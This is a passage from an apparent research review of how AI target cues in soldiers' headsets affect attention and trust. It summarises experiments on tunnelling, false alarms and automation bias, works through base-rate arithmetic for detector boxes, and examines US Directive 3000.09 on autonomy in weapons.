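The experiment's design may explain some of this gap. Participants could report only one object per trial, so someone who reported the tank first could not also report the device. A soldier on a street can keep looking after the first sighting, at least until someone starts shooting. The researchers also marked all the tanks and none of the soldiers, so the tanks themselves may have drawn some attention away from the device.

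The result fit what researchers had seen in pilots. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) recounts an early NASA test of head-up displays, which project flight data onto the pilot's view ahead. Two of the eight pilots never noticed an aircraft taxiing onto their runway. The test was small, and the head-up and conventional instruments showed their data in different formats. Wickens and a colleague later repeated it in a better simulator with more statistical power, placing the same symbols either over the pilot's view of the runway or lower down. Pilots still took longer to respond to an unexpected aircraft when the symbols were over the runway.

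Yeh and Wickens next examined what happens when some cues are wrong. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either always or 75% of the time. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports that cues again drew attention away from unexpected targets, but that people found more of these targets when the cues were only partly reliable. Presumably they looked around more because they could not count on the cue. Even so, when a cue marked the wrong object, they accepted it as the target 40% of the time, according to a later summary in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024).

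In a third study, *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) compared a helmet display with a handheld one. They describe a trade-off in which symbols on a helmet display clutter the view, while a handheld screen makes the user look away. They varied the precision of the cues in one experiment and the amount of clutter in another. Warden, summarising this line of research, reports that tunnelling was worse with the more immersive displays, which may be a further advantage of a forearm screen over a headset.

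### How a cue changes the search

A simple model of visual search explains both the benefit of a cue and part of its cost. Without help, a person checks objects one at a time until the target turns up, which on average happens about halfway through. Warden gives the expected search time as

T = a + tN/2

where a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond, t is the time needed to check one object, and N is the number of other objects. With a perfect cue, the person checks only the target, and the time falls to a + t.

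If a is 1 second, t is 0.2 seconds and there are 48 other objects, an unaided search takes 5.8 seconds and a cued one takes 1.2. The cue saves 4.6 seconds, but the soldier would have spent those seconds looking at other things. A soldier searching unaided in random order has an even chance of checking any particular doorway before finding the target. With the cue, the soldier goes straight to the target and may never look at the doorway.

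This cannot be the whole explanation, because the nuclear device in the 1998 experiment was close to the marked tank. The arrow drew people's eyes near the device, and many still did not report it. People can look almost directly at something and not notice it because their attention is on something else. The NASA pilots who missed the aircraft, for example, were facing the runway.

The timing of a cue also matters, because a soldier who sees the headset's cue first may already be deciding whether to shoot before looking at anything else on the street.

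The overlay can also hide details of the target. In the 1998 experiment, one version placed the aiming mark over the target and the other kept it at a fixed place on the display. Participants had to see which way a tank or soldier was facing to tell whether it was friendly. The Army participants did this 0.6 seconds faster when the mark was not over the target, though the civilians were about equally fast with both versions. A box with an empty centre should hide less than an aiming mark, but boxes around several people in a crowd would still overlap.

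A display becomes more cluttered as it marks more targets. In *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall*, Kumaran, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran searches with as many as 24 targets. They used upright arrows placed in the scene because that many arrows in one established style would have caused confusion.

Most of the evidence favours symbols attached to objects in the scene over symbols that stay in one place on the display. In the 1998 experiment, people found the nuclear device somewhat more often when the symbols were attached to the scene, but the difference was statistically reliable only when the device was near a soldier. Warden also found that cues attached to the scene made searches faster and more accurate, without a measurable increase in tunnelling. The problem seems to come from putting any symbols in front of the scene, because a soldier can lower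 a tablet but has to keep looking through a headset.

### Two later studies that did not confirm tunnelling

The US Army study *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* most closely resembled the task of a soldier wearing an AI headset. Forty-one male soldiers took part, and the researchers analysed the results of 40. Each soldier sat wearing a virtual-reality headset and guarded a simulated checkpoint. A figure in uniform walked towards them from 50 or 100 metres away, and they had to decide from its camouflage pattern whether to shoot it or let it pass. About ten civilians were in view at any time. The soldiers also had to report if a civilian appeared in one of four nearby windows.

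Each soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no mark. The software was designed to make mistakes, so three or four civilians usually had marks as well.

The marks made no notable difference to how often or how quickly the soldiers spotted the civilian in the window. They responded to 87.5% of these civilians overall. Even when they never looked directly at the civilian, they responded 72% of the time.

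This is weak evidence that boxes are harmless. The civilian in the window kept moving, could appear in only four places and showed up on about 80% of trials, so the soldiers knew what to expect and where. The researchers acknowledge all of this. The soldiers also had good reason to ignore the marks, since only one of the four or five in view was correct.

The soldiers do seem to have ignored the marks. They first looked at the approaching figure after about 0.7 to 0.9 seconds, and neither the box nor the glow made them any faster. A mark that does not draw attention to its target is unlikely to draw attention away from anything else. We can therefore learn little from the study about headsets whose boxes are usually right, which are the kind armies want to buy.

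Warden's 2024 dissertation used better cues. In three experiments, people searched for an ordinary object, such as a rock or a piece of metal, in a natural landscape. They used a 49-inch monitor in the first, an augmented-reality headset in the second and a virtual-reality simulation of walking along a path in the third. The cues were either always right or right 83% of the time. On about one trial in six, the scene also contained an explosive device, such as a pipe bomb or landmine. The cues never marked the device, but participants knew that finding it took priority.

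The cues made searches much faster on all three displays. The benefit was largest in the augmented-reality headset, which Warden attributes to its narrow field of view. People could not see targets at the edge of their vision, so without a cue they did not know which way to turn. Soldiers who wear such a headset may need cues partly because of its narrow field of view.

In each experiment, people missed the explosive device slightly more often when the ordinary object had a cue, but the difference was never statistically significant. Warden then pooled the results of about 120 participants and still found no significant difference (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval ran from about 1 percentage point fewer misses with cues to 10 points more.

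That interval is more informative than "not significant". The results are compatible with no tunnelling, but also with cues causing people to miss one extra bomb in ten, which would matter a great deal to an army. They are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the 19 points found in 1998, at least in these tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that Warden told participants to find both objects, while the earlier experiment let them report only one.

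### False alarms and misses

The effect of a cue also depends on the kind of mistakes the software makes. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), part-funded by the US Army's night-vision laboratory, provides the clearest comparison. Its 140 participants, 83 of them students and the rest recruited online, clicked on tanks in still pictures of grassland while software marked tanks with an icon. One group used software that left some tanks unmarked, while the other's marked every tank but also some houses. The reliability of each ranged from 25% to 100%.

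The software's misses did not reduce the number of tanks people found, even when the software was at its worst. Participants searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. When the software gave false alarms, even a fairly low error rate made people miss more tanks than they did with no software. Overall, the group with false alarms was more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the group whose software missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. False alarms did the most harm with distant targets, which people could not easily check themselves.

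Participants missed even tanks that had icons over them. The researchers suggest that false alarms led participants, who spent less time on each picture as false alarms increased, to give up. Both groups nevertheless reported similar levels of trust in the software, so soldiers may not be able to tell when a headset is making them worse at searching.

However, the comparison is flawed because the two groups had different numbers of tanks to find. At 25% reliability, the group with misses had 36 tanks, 9 of them marked. The group with false alarms had only 9 tanks, along with 27 marked houses. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the number of tanks, not the false icons, may explain some of the difference. The result is still relevant to a patrol, which also sees few real targets. The detector in the earlier street example, with about 15% of its boxes right, was less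 precise than the worst software in this experiment.

These results favour a higher confidence threshold. But the participants could compensate for the misses only because they had unlimited time and the tanks were in the open. A soldier with two seconds to look at a street cannot search for longer, and may assume an unmarked doorway is safe.

This finding is also in tension with the 2001 drone experiment, in which people noticed more of the unmarked targets when the cues were less reliable, but the two studies measured different things. People who doubt a cue can start looking beyond the marked object, but they can also stop looking carefully at anything when a scene is full of false cues. In any case, making the software less reliable is a poor way to keep soldiers alert.

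Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people look for one object among 48 in a room, either unaided or with one of several cues in a headset. The cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people followed most blindly when it was wrong. Warden's dissertation reports a similar but small effect when the display gave two cues at once, such as an arrow showing which way to turn and a highlight on the object. People were faster with two cues than with one, but made slightly more errors when the cues were wrong.

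In the drone experiment, Yeh and Wickens found that more realistic graphics had no direct effect on how much participants trusted the cues. They also found no direct effect of interacting with the scene, which half of the participants did by steering through the terrain (*Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, 2000).

### Possible remedies and their costs

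The Army's checkpoint study tested a soft glow meant to mark a target without drawing so much attention to it. Earlier research with still images had been encouraging. In a moving scene, the glow did not slow the soldiers' decisions. They judged the approaching figure at about 27 metres, much as they did with no mark, but let it come about 2 metres closer when a box marked it. However, they rated their frustration at 45 with the glow and 36 with no mark, and several said the glow hurt their eyes.

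The glow may even have made tunnelling worse. While it was on, soldiers responded to 90% of the civilians who appeared in a window at a set time, but only 81% of those who appeared while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. The researchers call this finding tentative. They had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of real headsets, and it may have flickered as the figure moved. An army should not assume that a subtle mark is safe, though a smoother glow might do better.

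Another remedy is to display the software's confidence level. The same Army study cites earlier work in which this reduced tunnelling among people using software to detect targets in images. It recommends putting the information next to an ordinary box instead of changing how the box looks. However, this gives soldiers one more thing to read and remember, and people often misunderstand probabilities. Gardony, Whitig and Okano have since used virtual reality to test several ways of showing uncertainty, with a threat assessment beside the target.

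A less precise cue could tell the soldier where to look without picking out one person. Warden cites laboratory work suggesting that small, precise cues are best when cues are reliable, and that larger, vaguer ones are better when cues are unreliable. People respond more slowly to the larger cues. In the search model above, if a cue narrowed the search to an area with the target and 10 other objects, the soldier would take an average of 2 seconds to find the target. That is 0.8 seconds slower than with a perfect cue, but the soldier would check about five other objects before finding the target, perhaps including the second man.

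Monfort and colleagues suggest that designers who cannot make cues reliable at long range could mark only nearby targets and tell soldiers to search the distance themselves. That would avoid the most harmful false alarms, but soldiers would lose help at the distances where they see worst. The researchers also want to limit how far soldiers can turn up a detector's sensitivity. A soldier who fears missing a gunman has reason to turn it all the way up, but doing so could make him miss more of them.

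Designers could also show cues only on request, or only after a delay. None of the experiments described here tested either option. With the same figures as before, a 2-second delay would let the soldier check 10 objects before the cue appeared, and finding the target would then take at most 3.2 seconds instead of 1.2. That seems worthwhile for a sentry watching a quiet road, but a soldier who has just walked into an ambush could die in those 2 seconds. A headset could let the wearer switch between immediate and delayed cues, although soldiers might then leave it on immediate all the time.

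The US Army Research Office helped to fund *Scene Awareness While Using Multiple Navigation Aids in AR Search* (2025), and the US Navy is paying for experiments on how the number and placement of cues affect search, according to NUILab's *AR visual search and cognitive load*. This research addresses how many marks a person can use before the marks become a hindrance, a practical question for any headset that combines detections from a whole squad and its drones.

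### From the simulator to a firefight

Soldiers took part in several of these experiments, but none of them was in danger. Cues probably draw attention in combat too, because the effect depends on how human attention works. In the 1998 experiment, cues sped up the search for mines about as much for Army personnel as for civilians, although with only eight people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

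The size of the effect is much harder to generalise to combat. Combat could make tunnelling worse, since fear and fatigue tend to narrow attention. Unmarked threats would also be rarer. Participants knew that a nuclear device or bomb would appear every six to ten trials, whereas a soldier might go weeks without seeing a second gunman beside a marked one.

Soldiers also have advantages over students at a screen. They train to scan a street systematically, they can hear as well as see, and their lives depend on noticing the second man. Monfort and colleagues accept that soldiers would be more motivated than their participants, but point out that long operations with little enemy contact reduce anyone's attention.

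Cues might be worth having even if the tunnelling effect is large. If the rates from 1998 held, marking every ordinary target in 100 searches would speed up all 100. About 10 of those searches would also involve an unmarked, more important threat, and the cues would make soldiers miss roughly 2 more of these threats. An army might accept that if the faster searches saved more lives than were lost to the extra misses. It would need to know both numbers for its own headset, and the experiments don't provide either of them.

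A squad should miss less than a single soldier would. Participants missed the nuclear device 28% of the time when the other target had no cue and 47% of the time when it had one. If four soldiers each missed a second man at those rates, and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would miss him 0.6% of the time without a cue and about 5% of the time with one, or eight times as often. Soldiers whose headsets share detections would not make unrelated mistakes, so the true figure with cues could be considerably higher. A squad leader could reduce this risk by having one soldier turn off the cues and watch everything else.

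## Experiments on whether soldiers believe the machine's identification

When a worn system labels a person, the soldier can err by accepting a wrong label or rejecting a correct one. Researchers have measured both errors, mostly with simulated friend-or-foe devices and target-recognition software. Soldiers also misidentify people unaided, so a fair test compares their errors with and without the system.

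### A mistake made without AI

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet.

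Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. It is hard to tell whether he is right, since every report he received agreed and he describes no contradictory evidence that software could have found. A reliable display of where the other Rangers were would have been the most obvious help, and it needs no AI. Ramos opposes letting AI make the decision, because close combat depends on judging intent and context. For example, a figure at an upstairs window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot.

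The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see movement as hostile. In an experiment described in *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and judged whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some patrols, the researchers warned them of a general threat. They then reported more enemies, but were not significantly better at recognising real ones. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, although the effect was only marginally significant.

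Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, cite estimates that put the rate of friendly fire at 10% to 15% in the two world wars, but warn that the evidence is poor. Since soldiers already fire on their own side by mistake, an imperfect machine could still save lives if they know when to believe it.

### What no reply means

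Before armies had AI that could recognise people, engineers tried to reduce friendly fire with a simpler device. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. The shooter sees a signal that means "friend". If there is no answer, the device can only label the target as unknown.

An unknown target might be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed or is blocked by dust. How often an unknown target is an enemy depends on who else is around, though it is tempting to read "unknown" as "enemy". In a hypothetical simulation with 50 friends and 50 enemies, where transponders work 90% of the time, the device would get no reply from 55 people, 50 of whom (91%) are enemies. On a street with 20 friendly soldiers, 10 enemies and 70 civilians, the same device would get no reply from 82 people, only 10 of whom (12%) are enemies.

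Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested how people use such a device, in experiments that Bryant summarises. Participants had difficulty estimating its reliability. They trusted it more if they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more if they trusted it, so someone with a wrong impression could easily rely on it too much or too little. Participants relied on the device appropriately when the researchers told them its true reliability.

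To decide what counted as appropriate, the researchers separated a person's ability to tell friend from enemy from that person's readiness to shoot. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, give the standard formulas:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H and F are the shares of enemies and friends, respectively, that the person shoots, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who shoots 84% of enemies and 16% of friends has a sensitivity of about 2 and a bias of 0. Someone who shoots 98% of enemies and 50% of friends has almost the same sensitivity but a bias of about −1, which means this person tells friend from enemy about as well but is much readier to shoot.

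Wang and colleagues could calculate the best bias for each situation from the share of enemies and the rewards and penalties for each outcome. An "unknown" reply makes it more likely that the target is an enemy, so participants should become somewhat readier to shoot. They were trusting the device too much if they shifted further than its reliability justified, and too little if they shifted less.

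In another experiment, the researchers varied how users activated the device and what form its reply took. These changes affected how much people said they trusted the device but generally not how much they relied on it. An army that only asks soldiers whether they trust a headset may therefore learn little about how much they will rely on it.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways of displaying reliability. People distinguished friend from enemy better when a graphic dimmed as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the identification than when it showed them separately. The US Army's checkpoint study instead recommended marking AI target cues with an ordinary box and putting the confidence information beside it. An army would need to test both designs on its own headset.

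### When friendly positions are ten seconds old

Bryant and Smith compared a friend-or-foe light on the rifle with a handheld map of friendly positions. Their 24 volunteers, defence research staff and students, guarded a simulated checkpoint. Figures appeared one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only enemies, recognisable by their weapon, uniform, walk and whether they were aiming a rifle. With either aid, volunteers shot more enemies and fewer friends than without one. The two aids worked about equally well.

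However, the map made volunteers more willing to shoot, while those with the light or no aid tended to hold fire. Perhaps volunteers treated the absence of a friendly symbol as permission to shoot. In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the map's updates by ten seconds, and volunteers shot significantly more friends. With that delay, a walking friend could be 14 metres from his symbol, so the map would show nobody where he stood.

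Telling volunteers about the delay did not solve the problem, even though people used the friend-or-foe device better once they knew its reliability. The two warnings give people different information. Someone who knows that one in ten "unknown" targets is a friend can be more cautious with all of them, but knowing that a symbol is ten seconds old does not reveal where the friend is now. Bryant and Smith note that real tracking systems at the time typically lagged by several minutes.

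The absolute error rates probably would not carry over to combat. Participants in pilot studies had been very reluctant to shoot, so the researchers told the volunteers that the enemies were about to attack an orphanage and that stopping them was critical. The simulation also contained no civilians. Civilians could make a tracker less useful, because even a perfect map of friendly soldiers would not help anyone distinguish an enemy from a civilian. Bryant later added them to a similar experiment for this reason, in *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking*.

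### How often a box is right

How far a soldier should believe an AI detector that marks armed people depends partly on what share of the people on the street are armed. Suppose a detector marks 95% of armed people and wrongly marks 5% of everyone else, and 2% of people on the street are armed. Among 10,000 people, it would mark 190 of the 200 who are armed and 490 of the 9,800 who are not. Only 190 of the 680 marked people, or about 28%, would be armed.

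If 20 in 100 people are armed, the same detector marks 1,900 armed people and 400 unarmed ones, so 83% of the boxes are right. The general formula is

share of boxes that are right = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the share of people who are armed, r is the share of armed people the detector marks, and f is the share of unarmed people it marks.

On the quieter street, 72% of the people marked with a box are unarmed, so a box is a very poor reason to shoot. It is still a good reason to look at someone, because a marked person is 14 times as likely to be armed as a person chosen at random, while only about one in 930 unmarked people is armed.

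A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 180 of the 190 armed people but only about 25 of the 490 unarmed ones, so about 88% of the people marked twice would be armed.

| People armed | Armed among those marked once | Armed among those marked by two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 28% | 88% |
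| 20 in 100 | 83% | 99% |
| 50 in 100 | 95% | 99.7% |

Requiring both checks lowers the share of armed people found from 95% to 90%. The second check helps much less if it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. If it wrongly confirmed half of the 490 unarmed people marked by the first check, only 42% of those marked twice would be armed. A soldier who looks at the man before seeing the box, or a camera on the other side of the street, would be a more independent check than a second headset running the same model.

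The soldier's own look is rarely as accurate as the second check in the table. A soldier looking at a distant figure at dusk might recognise 80% of armed people and mistake 20% of unarmed people for armed. If those mistakes were independent of the detector's, about 61% of the marked people whom the soldier also judged to be armed would be armed. That is much higher than the 28% for the detector alone, but nearly four in ten would still be unarmed.

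### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of how future officers and civilians respond to AI advice. In May 2025, they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, 45% of the 529 invited from a compulsory international relations course. The cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 respondents to a 2022 public survey in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

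Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds with feedback. They then did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft and some of its features obscured.

After answering, participants usually received advice and could then change their answer. The survey attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively trained and tested for the task or still in training and testing. The advice could be right or wrong, which made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

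Cadets changed their answers less often than the public, at 6.5% against 11.6% in the paper's text and 14% against 23% in its summary tables. In both sets of figures, the cadets' rate was about 60% of the public's. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advice. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The description made little difference to the public.

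Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets trust advice when they have good reason to. This habit is sensible if the adviser's description is true. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. A supplier's exaggerated test results could more easily mislead soldiers with the same habit.

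The researchers next looked for automation bias, measured as changing to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust one's own judgment over an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more reliable. They measured this as failing to adopt the AI's correct answer. For both, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

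| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The difference in automation bias is statistically significant, but the difference in algorithm aversion is not. The researchers also ran a regression on the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. It predicted that cadets would follow the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These figures are about twice those in the table because the table's percentages also include rounds in which the AI was right.

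The aversion figures are much less convincing. The paper says the analysis covered only AI advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But about 44% of the cadets' rounds came with AI advice, so the five easier rounds should have produced about 520 pieces of advice, matching or not, which is almost exactly the number analysed. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer therefore seems to count as averse to the algorithm. About half the advice was correct, so the 229 cases of aversion would be almost nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. That rate would be surprisingly high if those cadets had all first answered wrongly, but plausible if most were already right.

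We therefore can't conclude from these figures that people reject good AI advice more often than they follow bad advice, or that cadets and the public are equally averse to it. A better measure would include only people who answered wrongly and then received correct advice.

The lower automation bias among cadets looks more solid, but its cause is unclear. Participants chose between two answers, so the public's practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. The regression adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also answered three years earlier than the cadets, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots and seen their mistakes.

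Cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and more of them rejected than accepted the claim that AI is more accurate than humans. West Point also teaches them about AI and high-stakes decisions. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this education may help, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their regression gives little evidence that knowledge of AI made the difference, because neither that knowledge nor attitudes towards AI predicted who followed bad advice.

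Military personnel in the 2001 drone experiment had already shown automation bias by accepting false cues 40% of the time, although the paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence of it in a military population. The tasks differed in many ways. For example, the drone operators saw the cue before deciding, as the wearer of a headset would.

### Too much trust and too little

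Believing a wrong identification can be as deadly as dismissing a correct one. A soldier may shoot a civilian after believing a false "armed" box, be shot after dismissing a correct one, or shoot a comrade after ignoring a "friend" signal.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, note that operators often rely on alarms so little that the person and the alarm together detect problems less well than the alarm would alone. One explanation is that people compare their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves, so an overconfident operator may ignore a good alarm without particularly distrusting it.

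Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore a system, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Knocton and colleagues tested for this effect with 70 people from a Canadian university, who searched sonar images for naval mines. Software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It had two settings, both of which were right in 83% of images. One gave false alarms in 12% of the images without a mine, while the other gave them in 24% but missed fewer mines.

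The software did not help people once they had practised. They were right 84% of the time without it, and 81% or 82% of the time with it. They were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects when the software was set to flag mines more readily than when they had no software. People who were as good as the software did no better with its help than either did alone.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a similar result for another undersea detection task. People used the cues to a reasonable extent, but the cues did not improve their performance when they were alert. When people were tired, they trusted the cues less, although this may have been because they had used them for longer. Fatigue also made people more confident in their own false alarms. A soldier who has been fighting for twenty hours, like the Rangers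 in Khowst, may therefore be more confident in a mistaken identification when others most need to question it.

The University of Toronto and Canada's defence research agency built a simulator in which soldiers aimed a modified rifle at hard-to-identify targets while software put yellow boxes around some of them. Researcher Justin Hollands told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that people detected targets much better with the software, whichever type of target it was biased towards. Another researcher, Greg Jamieson, argued that designers should put less effort into perfecting the software and more into explaining its reliability to soldiers.

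Jamieson is right that imperfect software can help. It helps most when targets are hard to see and the software finds them better than an unaided soldier does, and less when a practised person already does as well as the software. But better detection does not by itself show that soldiers will shoot fewer of the wrong people.

### Warnings, training and experience

Telling people a system's reliability has the best experimental support, but the effects vary. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it led people to rely on the system appropriately. In the mine experiment, people who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the software more and kept a steady standard for reporting a mine, but they were no more accurate. Those who did not know the rate became readier to report a mine when the software gave more false alarms. In the Toronto simulator, people who knew which type of target the software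 favoured were more likely to favour that type too, so warning people about a bias can pass it on to them.

A reliability figure can also mislead soldiers who move to a different place. If a trainer says 83% of the detector's boxes are right, that figure may be accurate in a village full of fighters but far too high in a market where almost nobody is armed. The detector's error rates can also change with, for example, the light or local clothing. A useful briefing would give soldiers a figure for the area they are about to enter, or at least warn them when armed people are so rare that most boxes will be false.

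No experiment described here randomly assigned soldiers to receive training or not, then measured whether the trained group relied on AI more appropriately. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage the problem because they control how their people train, test equipment and follow procedures. This control is a good reason to try training, though an army would still have to find out what kind works.

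A short course could even increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that, in the full public survey, this bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. They also cite a review that concluded the most effective designs prompt people to check an algorithm's output independently. Complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An hour of practice at finding the software's mistakes may therefore do more good than an afternoon of slides about neural networks.

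Practice can make people better at a task even without feedback. In the mine experiment, people improved from 70% in their first test without the software to 84% in their second, although the researchers gave them no feedback during the tests. Learning when to believe the software is probably harder if nobody points out its mistakes. On patrol, a soldier who lets a marked man walk past may never find out whether the man was armed. Long experience with a good system can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Soldiers may therefore be more likely to accept a headset's mistake after it has been right for three months.

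Training on ordinary shooting ranges could also lead soldiers to trust the detector too much. If half the figures on a range are armed, 95% of the example detector's boxes are right, and soldiers learn to believe them. When the same soldiers patrol a street where 2 in 100 people are armed, only 28% of the boxes are right. An army could add long exercises among crowds in which most boxes are false, then show soldiers which ones they wrongly believed and which they wrongly ignored. It could run some of these exercises after soldiers have gone a night without sleep.

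## US policy on autonomy in weapons and its 2026 revision

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can find, choose or attack targets with little human help. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update, which does not appear to have been published yet. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and a headset that identifies armed people for a soldier might not count as part of one.

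The 2023 version changed policy less than its length suggests. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and later co-wrote the West Point study, called it "not a major policy change" and said it does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" once it is switched on. This includes weapons that a person watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and decide when to fire.

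A specific target group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a certain model. An operator who sends a drone to destroy the three tanks on a bridge has selected the targets, but one who sends it to destroy any tank it finds has left the selection to the drone.

The definitions can overlap because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its users intend. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission on their own but reportedly leave the final decision to an operator. Such a drone may therefore count as semi-autonomous only because of a setting or a standing order. The directive partly deals with this by barring commanders who lack senior approval from using or modifying a weapon in a way that would require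 it.

### Human judgment, tests and approvals

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That flexibility makes sense for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, where a person may be too slow to approve each shot. But a headset designer cannot tell from the phrase, for example, whether two seconds is long enough for a soldier to look at a man the display has marked with a box.

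The rules for displays and controls are more specific. Displays and controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, including which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A box that looks the same at a confidence score of 0.51 as at 0.98 arguably conflicts with the purpose of these rules. The maker could reply that "status" means whether the device is working, not its confidence score for one man.

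Testing has to be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts. The Department of Defense also counts human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as failures, which is one of the most useful parts of the directive for worn systems. If a detector wrongly marks a man carrying a shovel as a threat and the soldier shoots him, testers cannot exclude the soldier's mistake from their assessment. They would need to measure how often soldiers believe false markings, as well as how often the software produces them.

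However, the directive sets no threshold for unintended attacks. Developers must reduce them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and someone still has to decide which levels are acceptable.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, along with the research chief the first time and the acquisition chief the second. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals when the military need is urgent.

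Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against objects such as incoming missiles, and some non-lethal weapons for use against equipment. Developers must still test all these weapons and get a legal review.

The directive defines fielding as any operational use, even of a prototype. If the IVAS headset was part of a weapon system, the soldiers who said they wore it while patrolling the Mexican border were using a fielded system. The Pentagon may have decided whether its headsets count as part of a weapon system, but a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

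### A headset, a pair of glasses and a sight

The headset that only marks targets is the hardest of the three devices to classify. The directive covers only weapon systems, but its list of semi-autonomous functions includes "cuing potential targets to operators", which is what the headset does. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, people and services needed for self-sufficiency.

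An official could argue that the directive covers the headset because it and the rifle work together, especially if the headset, like IVAS, shows the picture from the rifle's sight. Another could answer that the rifle fires without the headset. The case for exclusion is stronger if the two aren't connected, because the headset then informs a person but doesn't release a weapon, and so may fall outside the directive. The Army would still have other rules on testing and safety, but those might not include the directive's requirements for human judgment.

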